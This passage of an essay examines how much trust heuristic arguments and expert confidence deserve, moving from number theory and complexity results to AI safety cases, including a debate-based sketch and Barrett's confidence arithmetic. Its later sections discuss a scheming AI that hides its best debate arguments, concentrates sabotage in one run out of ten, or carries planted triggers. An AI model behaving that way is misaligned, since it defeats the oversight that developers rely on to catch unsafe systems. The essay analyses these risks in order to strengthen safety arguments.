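Such a judgment can be reasonable but wrong. The number e^(π√163) equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, and someone who calculated just twelve decimal places would see only nines after the decimal point. They would naturally conclude that it is a whole number, since a number would be this close to a whole number by chance only about once in a trillion times. There is a reason for the nines, but it explains only why the number is very close to a whole number.

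### The principle for circuits

Researchers who doubt the no-coincidence principle have little to dispute while it remains informal, so ARC proposed an exact version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each circuit C maps a string of 3n bits to a string of 3n bits, and has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

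For a circuit that scrambles its inputs thoroughly, P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and one would expect 1,024 of them to violate P. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

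ARC conjectures that there is always some such reason and that a computer could check it. More exactly, there is a checking algorithm V that takes a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time (its running time is at most a fixed power of the size of what it reads), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has P, some advice makes V accept, and the length of this advice is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
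- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that every circuit with no bad input has a short proof that it has none. Most experts do not believe that NP = coNP, and Gowers calls it an "extraordinary" consequence. ARC's version is much weaker because V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks P.

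ARC gives an example in which V would often be wrong. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. The expected number of violations in the scrambled part is about one, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. V has to accept the circuits that have P. Since nothing visible distinguishes them from the rest, V would presumably accept the rest as well. An accepted explanation therefore doesn't establish that P holds, or even that it probably does.

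ARC says it wants to know if the conjecture is false, because that could make it lose faith that neural networks have explanations and change its research direction. If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. Even the belief that such arguments exist would then have to rely on an argument short of proof.

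### Does every truth have a plausible argument?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, considers whether every true mathematical statement has at least a convincing heuristic explanation. Kurt Gödel proved that no sound system of proof covers every truth of arithmetic, by constructing a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". Aaronson applies the same construction to explanations. Suppose that a program E checks explanations and accepts them only for true statements. Now consider the sentence

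"This sentence has no explanation that E accepts."

If the sentence is false, E accepts an explanation of a false statement, which contradicts the assumption. The sentence is therefore true, and it has no explanation that E accepts. A system of explanations that a computer can check and that never errs is in effect a proof system, so Gödel's theorem applies to it.

Aaronson then considers a weaker idea, which he credits to Christiano, that every truth may have at least a plausibility argument, one that further thought might overturn. The corresponding sentence is "this sentence has no plausibility argument that the program accepts". If it is true, it is a truth without a plausibility argument. If it is false, the program has accepted a plausible argument for a falsehood, which is allowed, but the argument's existence shows that its conclusion is false. Aaronson finds this very strange, though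 he leaves open the possibility that some useful system of plausibility arguments exists.

This rules out a checker that accepts an argument for every truth of arithmetic and never accepts one for a falsehood. It does not refute ARC's conjecture, because V is allowed to make mistakes and only has to handle finite circuits. The lack of a perfect checker is a modest loss for AI safety, since developers only need good arguments about particular systems. But they do need to know how often accepted arguments are wrong, and the history of number theory gives some idea.

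### How many twin primes are there?

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many. A heuristic argument for it starts from the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in every ln n numbers near a large number n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for all n below 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs, but there are actually 440,312.

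The same calculation would predict just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The estimate therefore has to take account of divisibility, one small prime at a time:

- n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, but independence would make this happen only a quarter of the time. The estimate has to be doubled.
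- Neither number is divisible by 3 in one case out of three, whereas independence gives 4/9. The estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4.
- For any larger prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is slightly less than 1.

The factors multiply to about 1.32, and the corrected estimate is 440,368 pairs, only 56 more than the actual count. For numbers that differ by 1, the factor for divisibility by 2 is zero, so the corrected estimate is zero.

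The estimated number of twin primes grows without limit as n grows, and this is the main reason mathematicians believe the conjecture. It was still unproven in September 2026, when Mackenzie (2026) reported on a related record in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*.

### Where Cramér's model went wrong

In the 1930s Harald Cramér studied a simpler random model, in which each number n is prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Mathematicians knew its predictions for pairs of primes were wrong. But it seemed to predict well how many primes a long stretch of numbers contains, because the effects of small divisors should average out.

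For example, the model predicts about (ln x)² primes in a stretch of length (ln x)³ that starts at x. According to the model, the percentage error should shrink to zero as x grows, but Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that it doesn't. Infinitely many of these stretches contain more primes than predicted by at least some fixed percentage, and infinitely many contain fewer by at least some fixed percentage. The same is true if the cube is replaced by any other power above 1.

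A smaller example shows the cause. If we cross out every multiple of the 168 primes below 1,000 from a million consecutive numbers, about 81,000 numbers are left on average. Among the first million numbers, only 78,331 are left (1 and the primes between 1,000 and a million), about 3 percent fewer. If M is the product of the 168 primes, adding a multiple of M to a number doesn't change which of those primes divide it, so the same shortage occurs in the million numbers after every multiple of M. These stretches have fewer numbers that could be prime, so on average they have fewer primes.

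As the limit grows beyond 1,000, the shortage approaches 11 percent if the stretch is as long as the square of the limit. For other lengths, the shortage is smaller or turns into a surplus. Cramér's model ignored divisibility, so it could not predict any of this. Andrew Granville later proposed a model that first removes the multiples of small primes and then chooses at random from the remaining numbers. It predicts that the largest gaps between primes are at least 12 percent longer than Cramér thought.

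Sometimes nobody finds such a neat correction. Joshua Zelinsky, commenting on Aaronson's post, applied a similar estimate to Fermat's equation, xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ. There are about N³ ways to choose x, y and z up to N. The two sides can differ by as much as about Nᵏ, so each choice has roughly a 1/Nᵏ chance of making them equal. The expected number of solutions of about size N is therefore N³⁻ᵏ. For k = 2, this number grows with N, and there are infinitely many solutions. For k = 4, it shrinks so fast that the expected total stays finite. For k = 3, it stays about the same each time N doubles, so there should be infinitely many solutions, but there are none. According to Zelinsky, people have proposed repairs to the heuristic, but none is very satisfying.

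All three estimates assumed independence until someone pointed out a connection. ARC's explanations of networks would do the same. The twin prime estimate is trustworthy because mathematicians have compared the corrected version with the actual primes on many questions. Cramér's model passed the rough checks people had in mind but failed a finer one.

### Two grounds for belief

A mathematician may believe a statement because an estimate deduced from known structure supports it. The estimate gives a number that can turn out to be wrong, and an error usually reveals structure that the estimate left out. A mathematician may also believe that a problem has no fast algorithm because many experts have looked for one and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the experts were to succeed if an algorithm existed, which hardly anyone can estimate. Developers who look for failures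 in a model and find none have the same difficulty.

The two grounds can overlap. In a comment under the post on Gödel, Aaronson wrote that people often explain a statement by listing every known reason for it to be false and ruling each one out. That is more systematic than failing to find a counterexample, but it still misses reasons nobody knows.

The usual case for P≠NP is more than a record of experts getting stuck, though it is not a calculation like the one for twin primes. Thousands of problems are known to be NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Thousands of others have fast algorithms. Gowers quotes Aaronson's argument that a single problem on both lists would have proved P = NP, so P≠NP has had thousands of chances to be refuted.

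Bill Gasarch compared this with two weaker hypotheses in a document he wrote around 2024. He published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after both hypotheses had turned out to be false. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many people had tried to find substantially faster algorithms for these problems, which Gasarch called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to each hypothesis, and no theorem linked the hypotheses to a class as large as NP. His only other support for them was his opinion that they were true.

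### What 2026 settled

| Statement | What it claims or implies | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | Finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 steps are enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 steps are enough |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero | False |
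| Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimization problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is NP-hard | True |
| Riemann hypothesis | The number of primes stays about as close to its expected value as a random model suggests | True |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) contains the first two refutations, which both come from one new way of multiplying long, thin tables of numbers. An AI model at Anthropic found the original proof. One group of experts had tried almost the same approach years earlier with different algebraic ingredients. People may therefore have narrowly missed a faster algorithm during the decades of failure that had looked like evidence that none existed. The experts' error was also small in practice, since the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps for a billion numbers by less than 2 percent, even ignoring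 overhead.

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. OpenAI's algorithm replaces the n in the exponent with something of order n log log n / √(log n), which shrinks toward a zero fraction of n as n grows. This refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, though the many hardness results derived from the two may still be true. Anthropic gives its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

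In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The experts were wrong about the hypothesis as they had stated it, but this algorithm gives them no reason to change their minds about any problem that a computer will ever solve.

The speed of multiplying large square tables of numbers is an even clearer case of weakly supported confidence. Many experts thought that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n tables would grow roughly as n². Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2, without a strong argument for it. OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Experts like tidy answers, as Gasarch describes in Computational Complexity's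 *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). Some people had thought that 1.5, which he calls a "pretty number", was the best possible approximation ratio for a route-planning problem. In 2020 researchers beat it by one part in about 10³⁶.

The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was stronger. The hypothesis would follow if the primes behave as a natural random model predicts, and that model had made many other accurate predictions. Mathematicians had also proved similar statements about related functions. But Andrew Odlyzko, who calculated many of the relevant values, remained agnostic because the function in question settles into its typical behaviour very slowly. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee used the company's models to prove a generalized version on November 20, with 17.4 million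 lines of computer-checked proof.

Experts had never agreed on whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true, so its proof is little evidence of how reliable their judgment is. But it does show how poorly they can foresee why a statement is true. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, yet she called the central construction in OpenAI's proof "alien craziness" in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

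Some beliefs about hardness turned out to be right. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of P≠NP that experts had regarded since the late 1970s as an easier first step toward it. When OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known reasons to think NP problems extremely hard, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P≠NP only from 97 to 95 percent, because it had other support. He raised it to 96 percent in Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He was also right about a conjecture on quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, as he noted in Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

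### How often were the experts right?

A few famous cases don't establish a success rate. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

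These figures do not show how often the experts had expected the answer, because a counterexample can confirm what most of them suspected and a general proof can overturn what they believed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, and that count has the same limitation.

Even a complete tally of expectations would be hard to interpret, because the resolved problems are not a random sample. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 resolved ones are less than 10 percent, and expectations about the rest might be correct at a very different rate. Questions about hardness add another bias, because a single algorithm can refute the claim that a problem is hard, while proving the claim requires ruling out every possible algorithm.

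Suppose experts hold 100 beliefs of this kind and are right about 90. Researchers find algorithms that refute five of the ten false beliefs, but prove only two of the 90 true ones. Five of the seven settled beliefs were wrong, so the experts look much less reliable than they are. The refutations of 2026 therefore show that a long record of failed attempts can mislead, but not how often it does.

Forecasts recorded before the answers were known would help more. Gowers's 90 percent confidence in the Riemann hypothesis is one example, but one correct forecast would hardly distinguish someone who is right 90 percent of the time from someone who is right 70 percent of the time. We would need dozens of such forecasts, scored separately for beliefs that came from deduced estimates and beliefs that came mainly from failed searches.

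### From primes to trained networks

Assuming there is no hidden structure is much riskier for a trained network than for the primes, even if the calculation is the same. Training selects weights that make the network look good to its developers, whereas nobody selected the primes to look random.

Gowers also limits his principle to natural statements. Roughly, the fewer arbitrary constants needed to express a statement, the more natural it is. By this standard a claim about one trained network is extremely unnatural, because the only known way to state it exactly is to write out billions or trillions of weights. ARC's conjecture goes further here, since it covers every reversible circuit with the property P, however arbitrary the circuit looks.

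But the conjecture limits V's mistakes only for random circuits. Suppose that V accepts one random circuit in 100, as the conjecture allows. Someone who tries random circuits until V accepts one will need about 100 attempts, and the accepted circuit will almost certainly lack P, because hardly any random circuits have it. Similarly, training a network until a checker accepts an argument for its safety could select for a network that the checker wrongly accepts. ARC offers the conjecture as a reason to think that explanations exist, which is different from using V to certify a network optimized against it.

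The principle is also of limited help with rare triggers. In the 40-bit filter, a bad input would be a one-in-a-million coincidence unless someone had planted it. An engineer who finds one should therefore suspect that the programmer planted it, but until one is found there is no coincidence to explain. A model's good behaviour in tests surely has a reason, as the twelve nines in e^(π√163) do, but that reason may apply only to the tests.

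AI researchers can partly adopt the way number theorists test their estimates. Number theorists can compare the predicted number of twin primes below 100 million with the actual count, and then rely on the same method for ranges too large for any computer to count. Researchers could likewise compare deduced estimates of a network's behaviour with samples for events common enough to count, and then use the same method for rarer ones. ARC has done this for random networks. The comparison would be weaker evidence for a trained network, because a hidden trigger may not affect any of the common events. It would be more convincing if researchers also planted triggers in some networks and found that they could detect the change from their estimates.

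Confidence that comes from failed searches transfers more directly to safety arguments. No one refuted the 3SUM hypothesis while people did most of the searching, but it was refuted in 2026, soon after AI systems became much better at finding algorithms. Similarly, if a developer trusts a safety argument because its staff and current models have found no flaw, a more capable model may find one within months, and that model may also be the system whose safety the argument was meant to establish.

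## How is confidence in a safety argument assessed?

Anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system has to judge how likely a flaw in the argument for its safety is and how much harm that flaw could do, because they cannot wait until the argument is beyond all criticism. Engineers in other industries make this judgment using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

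*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapted the idea to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. By its definition, a developer has to estimate that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 percent. For today's weaker systems, the developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. As systems improve, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop them, and later that they would behave well even though they could do otherwise. For the most powerful systems, people might have to rely on AI advisers they have reason to trust.

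### Claims, evidence and doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through an example about cyberattacks. The developer claims that if a new type of AI-assisted attack appears, it will detect the attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. It supports this with three narrower claims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
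- The developer updates its safety case within five days of the detection.
- If the updated case no longer holds, the developer takes the system offline within one day.

The times for the steps, one, five and one, add up to seven only if no time passes between the steps. Barrett and colleagues therefore include "there are no delays" as a separate claim in the case, so that a reviewer can question it. Evidence supports each of the narrower claims. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, together with a claim that the test resembled a real emergency.

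A defeater is a specific doubt that would weaken or overturn an argument if true. It can contradict a claim directly, as a record of an earlier shutdown that took three days would. It can discredit the evidence, for example by showing that someone misread the clock during the test. Or it can leave the evidence intact but undermine the inference from it to the claim. In the worked example, there are signs that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure, so a successful test in calm conditions is weak evidence of what would happen in a real emergency.

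Reviewers investigate each defeater until they can refute or confirm it. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the argument, perhaps by letting an outside body order the shutdown. Until reviewers settle a defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, however good the rest of the case is. The developer may accept a doubt that nobody can settle, but then has to record it and assess the risk.

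People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that other people, including outsiders, look for flaws in it. They mention outside reviewers of a missile defence system who discovered that it might launch by accident. But a search for flaws can miss some, just as a search for bad inputs can, so a safety case may still be flawed after its writers have answered every doubt that anyone has raised.

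Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater (a specific doubt about the argument) should restore the earlier confidence or increase it. The answer depends on how likely the reviewers would have been to confirm the doubt if it had been correct, as with any search that finds nothing.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the argument

Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe this year is at most one in a million, and a reviewer is 90 percent confident that the argument for this is sound. The one in a million is part of the claim, while the 90 percent describes how much the reviewer trusts the reasoning and evidence behind it.

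Barrett and colleagues compare assessing confidence in a safety argument to judging a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If 19 in 20 such forecasts have been right, people can be 95 percent confident in the next one based on that record. Nobody has a comparable record for arguments that a very capable AI system is safe.

A developer can often gain confidence in a safety argument by making a weaker claim. For example, a reviewer might be 99 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a thousand, but less confident in a stricter limit. Which claim is more useful depends on what happens if the argument is wrong, and the reviewer can't determine that from either the confidence level or the limit alone.

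People can also be highly confident for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how much the evidence changed someone's confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, 1,000 hours of testing changed it by only four percentage points.

### Seven components at 99.3 percent

The conclusion in the cyberattack example depends on all seven components of the argument. Each of the three narrower claims needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant, which makes six, and the seventh is the absence of delays. Barrett and colleagues asked how confident someone would have to be in each component to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion.

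If the components are independent and each has probability p, the probabilities multiply:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

The other method adds up the doubts. Each component has a doubt of 1 − p, and together they may use up 5 percent:

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Both methods require about 99.3 percent confidence in every component. Summing the doubts does not require the components to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming this. If the doubts overlap, the total doubt about the conclusion is smaller than their sum. For example, if all seven components would fail together or not at all, 99.3 percent confidence in each gives 99.3 percent confidence in the conclusion.

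Confidence in the conclusion falls sharply when the probabilities are lower. Barrett and colleagues gave the evidence for the three claims illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent and attached some doubt to the other components as well. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20 percent confidence in the conclusion. The doubts added up to more than 100 percent, so the method of summing them guaranteed no minimum level of confidence.

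This is only a fragment of a safety case. A case with 70 necessary components would need about 99.93 percent confidence in each to reach the same 95 percent overall. The calculation also penalises honesty, because a developer can get a higher score by leaving out a doubtful premise. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues used, say that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them to compare versions of the same case. Of 19 practitioners interviewed in a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

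Assessing confidence also requires estimates for the individual components. To produce these estimates, Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of human experts, which makes them easier to reproduce. This is an advantage over a developer's private hunch, but similar models can make the same mistake every time.

### More than one argument

Confidence rises if a developer has several arguments, each of which would be enough on its own. If two independent arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so there is a 96 percent chance that at least one is sound.

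Two independent arguments together give 95 percent confidence if each reaches about 78 percent. If each argument has seven components, the confidence needed in each component falls from 99.3 percent with one argument to about 96.4 percent with two and about 93.6 percent with three.

Independence matters much more between backup arguments than within a single argument. A shared weakness makes a chain of necessary claims slightly safer than it looks, but it makes a set of backup arguments much less safe. Suppose two backup arguments each have a 20 percent chance of failure, and half of that chance comes from a premise they share, such as that the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. The chance that both fail is then about 11 percent, compared with 4 percent if they were independent.

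### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can also give a tiny probability of harm and be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. The argument is either sound or flawed, so harm can happen in one of two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add up:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

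If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that figure is only P(harm | sound), the probability of harm given that the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, there is a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

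The formula is hard on the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ that comes from multiplying three independent conditions of 10⁻⁶ each. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the three conditions always occur together. In that case the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, so the total is

10⁻¹⁸ × 0.99 + 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁸.

This is ten billion times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the doubt about independence. More precise measurements of the three conditions would hardly help. If each turned out to be ten times rarer, the original estimate would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻²¹, but the total would fall only tenfold. For the original 10⁻¹⁸ to be roughly right, the chance that the independence assumption is wrong would have to be no more than about one in a trillion.

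For a service with ten million requests a day, the 10⁻⁸ means a 99 percent chance of practically no catastrophes and a 1 percent chance of ten a day. This differs from a steady failure rate of 10⁻⁸, which would mean one catastrophe about every ten days. The average is the same, but the two cases call for different precautions. If the conditions do occur together, close monitoring would reveal it within hours, though that may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

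Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often careful arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in calculation, in the model of the situation, and in the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they had expected.

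A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors but does not reduce the other two kinds of error. The independence of the three conditions is an assumption of the model.

A safety argument can be flawed even when its conclusion holds up, as happened with a particle collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had put the risk that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year, partly because similar natural collisions had not destroyed the planets and stars people can see. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the argument and arrived at an even lower risk.

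This matters for the term P(harm | flawed), which is usually the hardest to estimate. A bad argument for safety does not make a system dangerous. For a collider, most physicists would expect no disaster even if the safety report were worthless. It is harder to be that confident about a very capable AI system. If someone would put the risk at 20 percent without the safety argument, and there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is worthless, the chance of a flawed argument adds 0.2 percent to the risk. This is twice the threshold Clymer and colleagues used as an example, even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound.

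Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower a risk estimate that is close to zero, because the estimate has hardly any room to fall. They accept the objection that uncertainty could as easily lower a risk as raise it, but only for moderate estimates. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if that argument had a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the report's estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

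They recommend backup arguments as a remedy, and found a good example in a safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider. Its physicists argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, other physics suggests that they could not lose their electric charge, which they would have to do for the collider to be more dangerous than cosmic rays. If that is wrong too, the long lives of certain stars rule out black holes that would swallow the Earth quickly. An AI developer would likewise want each backup argument to hold even if the one before it fails.

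### What an expert's confidence is worth

Engineers sometimes reason that high confidence in a strong claim lets them safely treat a weaker one as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates when this is justified.

Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 uses, and will say nothing more. In the worst case that fits this statement, the system fails exactly once in 2,000 uses if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance that it fails on its next use is

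0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,

or about one in 95. In general, for a claimed failure rate y and a doubt x, the bound is x + y − xy. This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with P(harm | flawed) set to 1.

The bound on the probability of failure can never be smaller than the expert's doubt about the claim. By this reasoning, an expert who is 99.9 percent confident that a model causes a catastrophe at most once in a billion requests has justified a bound of only about one in 1,000. An expert needs 99.91 percent confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 to treat a rate of one in 1,000 as certain.

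A few successful uses can lower the bound a lot, because a system that always fails would fail on the first use. In the example, 50 uses without a failure lower the bound from 0.010495 to 0.000573, close to the expert's claim of 0.0005. But this assumes that the 50 uses resemble later ones. More successes also can't lower the bound below 0.0005 unless the expert gives some chance to the system having no faults.

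Bishop and colleagues had in mind the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, whose protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Later tests supported this less demanding figure. The engineers solved the problem by relying less on the software, and AI developers can do the same with a model as long as a simpler system can act as its backup.

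### A case that joins theorems to observations

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines a possible semi-formal safety argument for a capable AI system. The system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper before the company resets the data centre.

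The company trains the system through debate. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, says how probable each claim is. A simulated human judge decides the final point, and the copies receive rewards accordingly. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy for both. The case has four main claims:

- Training has brought both copies close to their best possible play.
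- When both play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps errors that rare while the system is in use.
- Errors that rare cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues connect good play in a debate with truth by imagining an ideal but impractically large process that follows up every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. A debate follows a single path through this tree of arguments and should reach nearly the same answer, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence of which moves were best.

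| Premise | Support it needs | State of that support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play close to optimally | Proof | Missing |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as the ideal process | Proof | Missing, though a new form of debate looked promising |
| Training has levelled off | Measurements during training | Available in principle |
| Neither copy avoids good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | "Exploration guarantees" | Nobody knows how to get robust ones |
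| Small errors in the probabilities do not change the answer | Unknown | Blank |
| Judges have little systematic bias | Trial debates | Little data |
| Errors stay rare in use | Continued training, correctly set up | Depends on the company |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks | Plausible only for this restricted setting |

None of these premises has been proved. Older related theorems include one showing that debaters with unlimited computing power could let a judge with modest resources settle a very large class of questions. Nobody can build such debaters, so the theorem is a reason to study debate but can't serve as a premise about an actual system.

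The blank entry is a less serious problem than the missing exploration guarantees. In the form of debate that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, a question whose answer depends on tiny changes in probability gets no answer, which makes the system less useful but not unsafe. Without exploration guarantees, a copy could hide its best arguments, so training that has levelled off doesn't show that the copy is playing well.

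The last claim also needs care. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, of which one is bad on average, and needs ten bad actions in the same run to sabotage the research. If bad actions are independent, the chance of ten in one run is about one in nine million. But a system that is trying to do harm could behave perfectly in nine runs and take all ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average. Without independence, the average guarantees only that at most one run in ten ends in sabotage. Buhl and colleagues recognise the danger of coordination between runs and want to reset the data centre to prevent it, but a reset does not stop copies of the same model from reasoning alike.

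The sketch therefore bounds how often the system errs and relies on the deployment setting to make each error survivable. Buhl and colleagues say that their last two claims no longer hold where a single action could be disastrous. They judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", but think it could be combined with independent arguments. The sketch is valuable as a research plan because it turns a vague hope about debate into a list of gaps that someone could try to fill.

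### Would companies make such a case?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system is retired. Many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and their argument is that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft would not be accepted on the basis of test flights alone, which are only one part of the argument for its safety. Its makers also reduce the danger through decisions at every stage of development.

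They warn that the result could be "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made. They also object that one published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim into seven components, which show how much the missing argument has to cover. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because its argument is based on how the company trains the system. But the sketch also includes little about earlier choices, such as what kind of model to build.

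Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases once the stakes are high. He means a case showing that the total risk of an existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime is below about 0.25 percent. He thinks companies have less than a 20 percent chance of producing one if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts.

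Much of his reasoning concerns scheming. He thought it perhaps 15 percent likely that research on a model's design and behaviour would turn out very favourably, and even then he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming only to about 3 percent. Getting from there to 0.25 percent requires a further reduction of about twelvefold. Safeguards that assume the model is hostile might supply a factor of ten, but he saw perhaps a 40 percent chance that this would be infeasible at a cost a company could bear. The company would also have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers.

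He does not expect a company to stop if it cannot make the safety case. A pause might last years, and the company might lose its place among the leaders. He thinks a relatively responsible company should probably carry on, since it can use its AI to reduce the risks that others create. He would rather researchers look for evidence of danger than build tests that matter only if the AI passes them.

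These probabilities are one person's judgment, and someone who already thinks scheming is unlikely would need much less evidence. But the practice that Feakins and colleagues recommend would not remove the difficulty, because a developer could document every design decision from the first day and still have no way to bring 3 percent down to 0.25 percent.

### What "low" means

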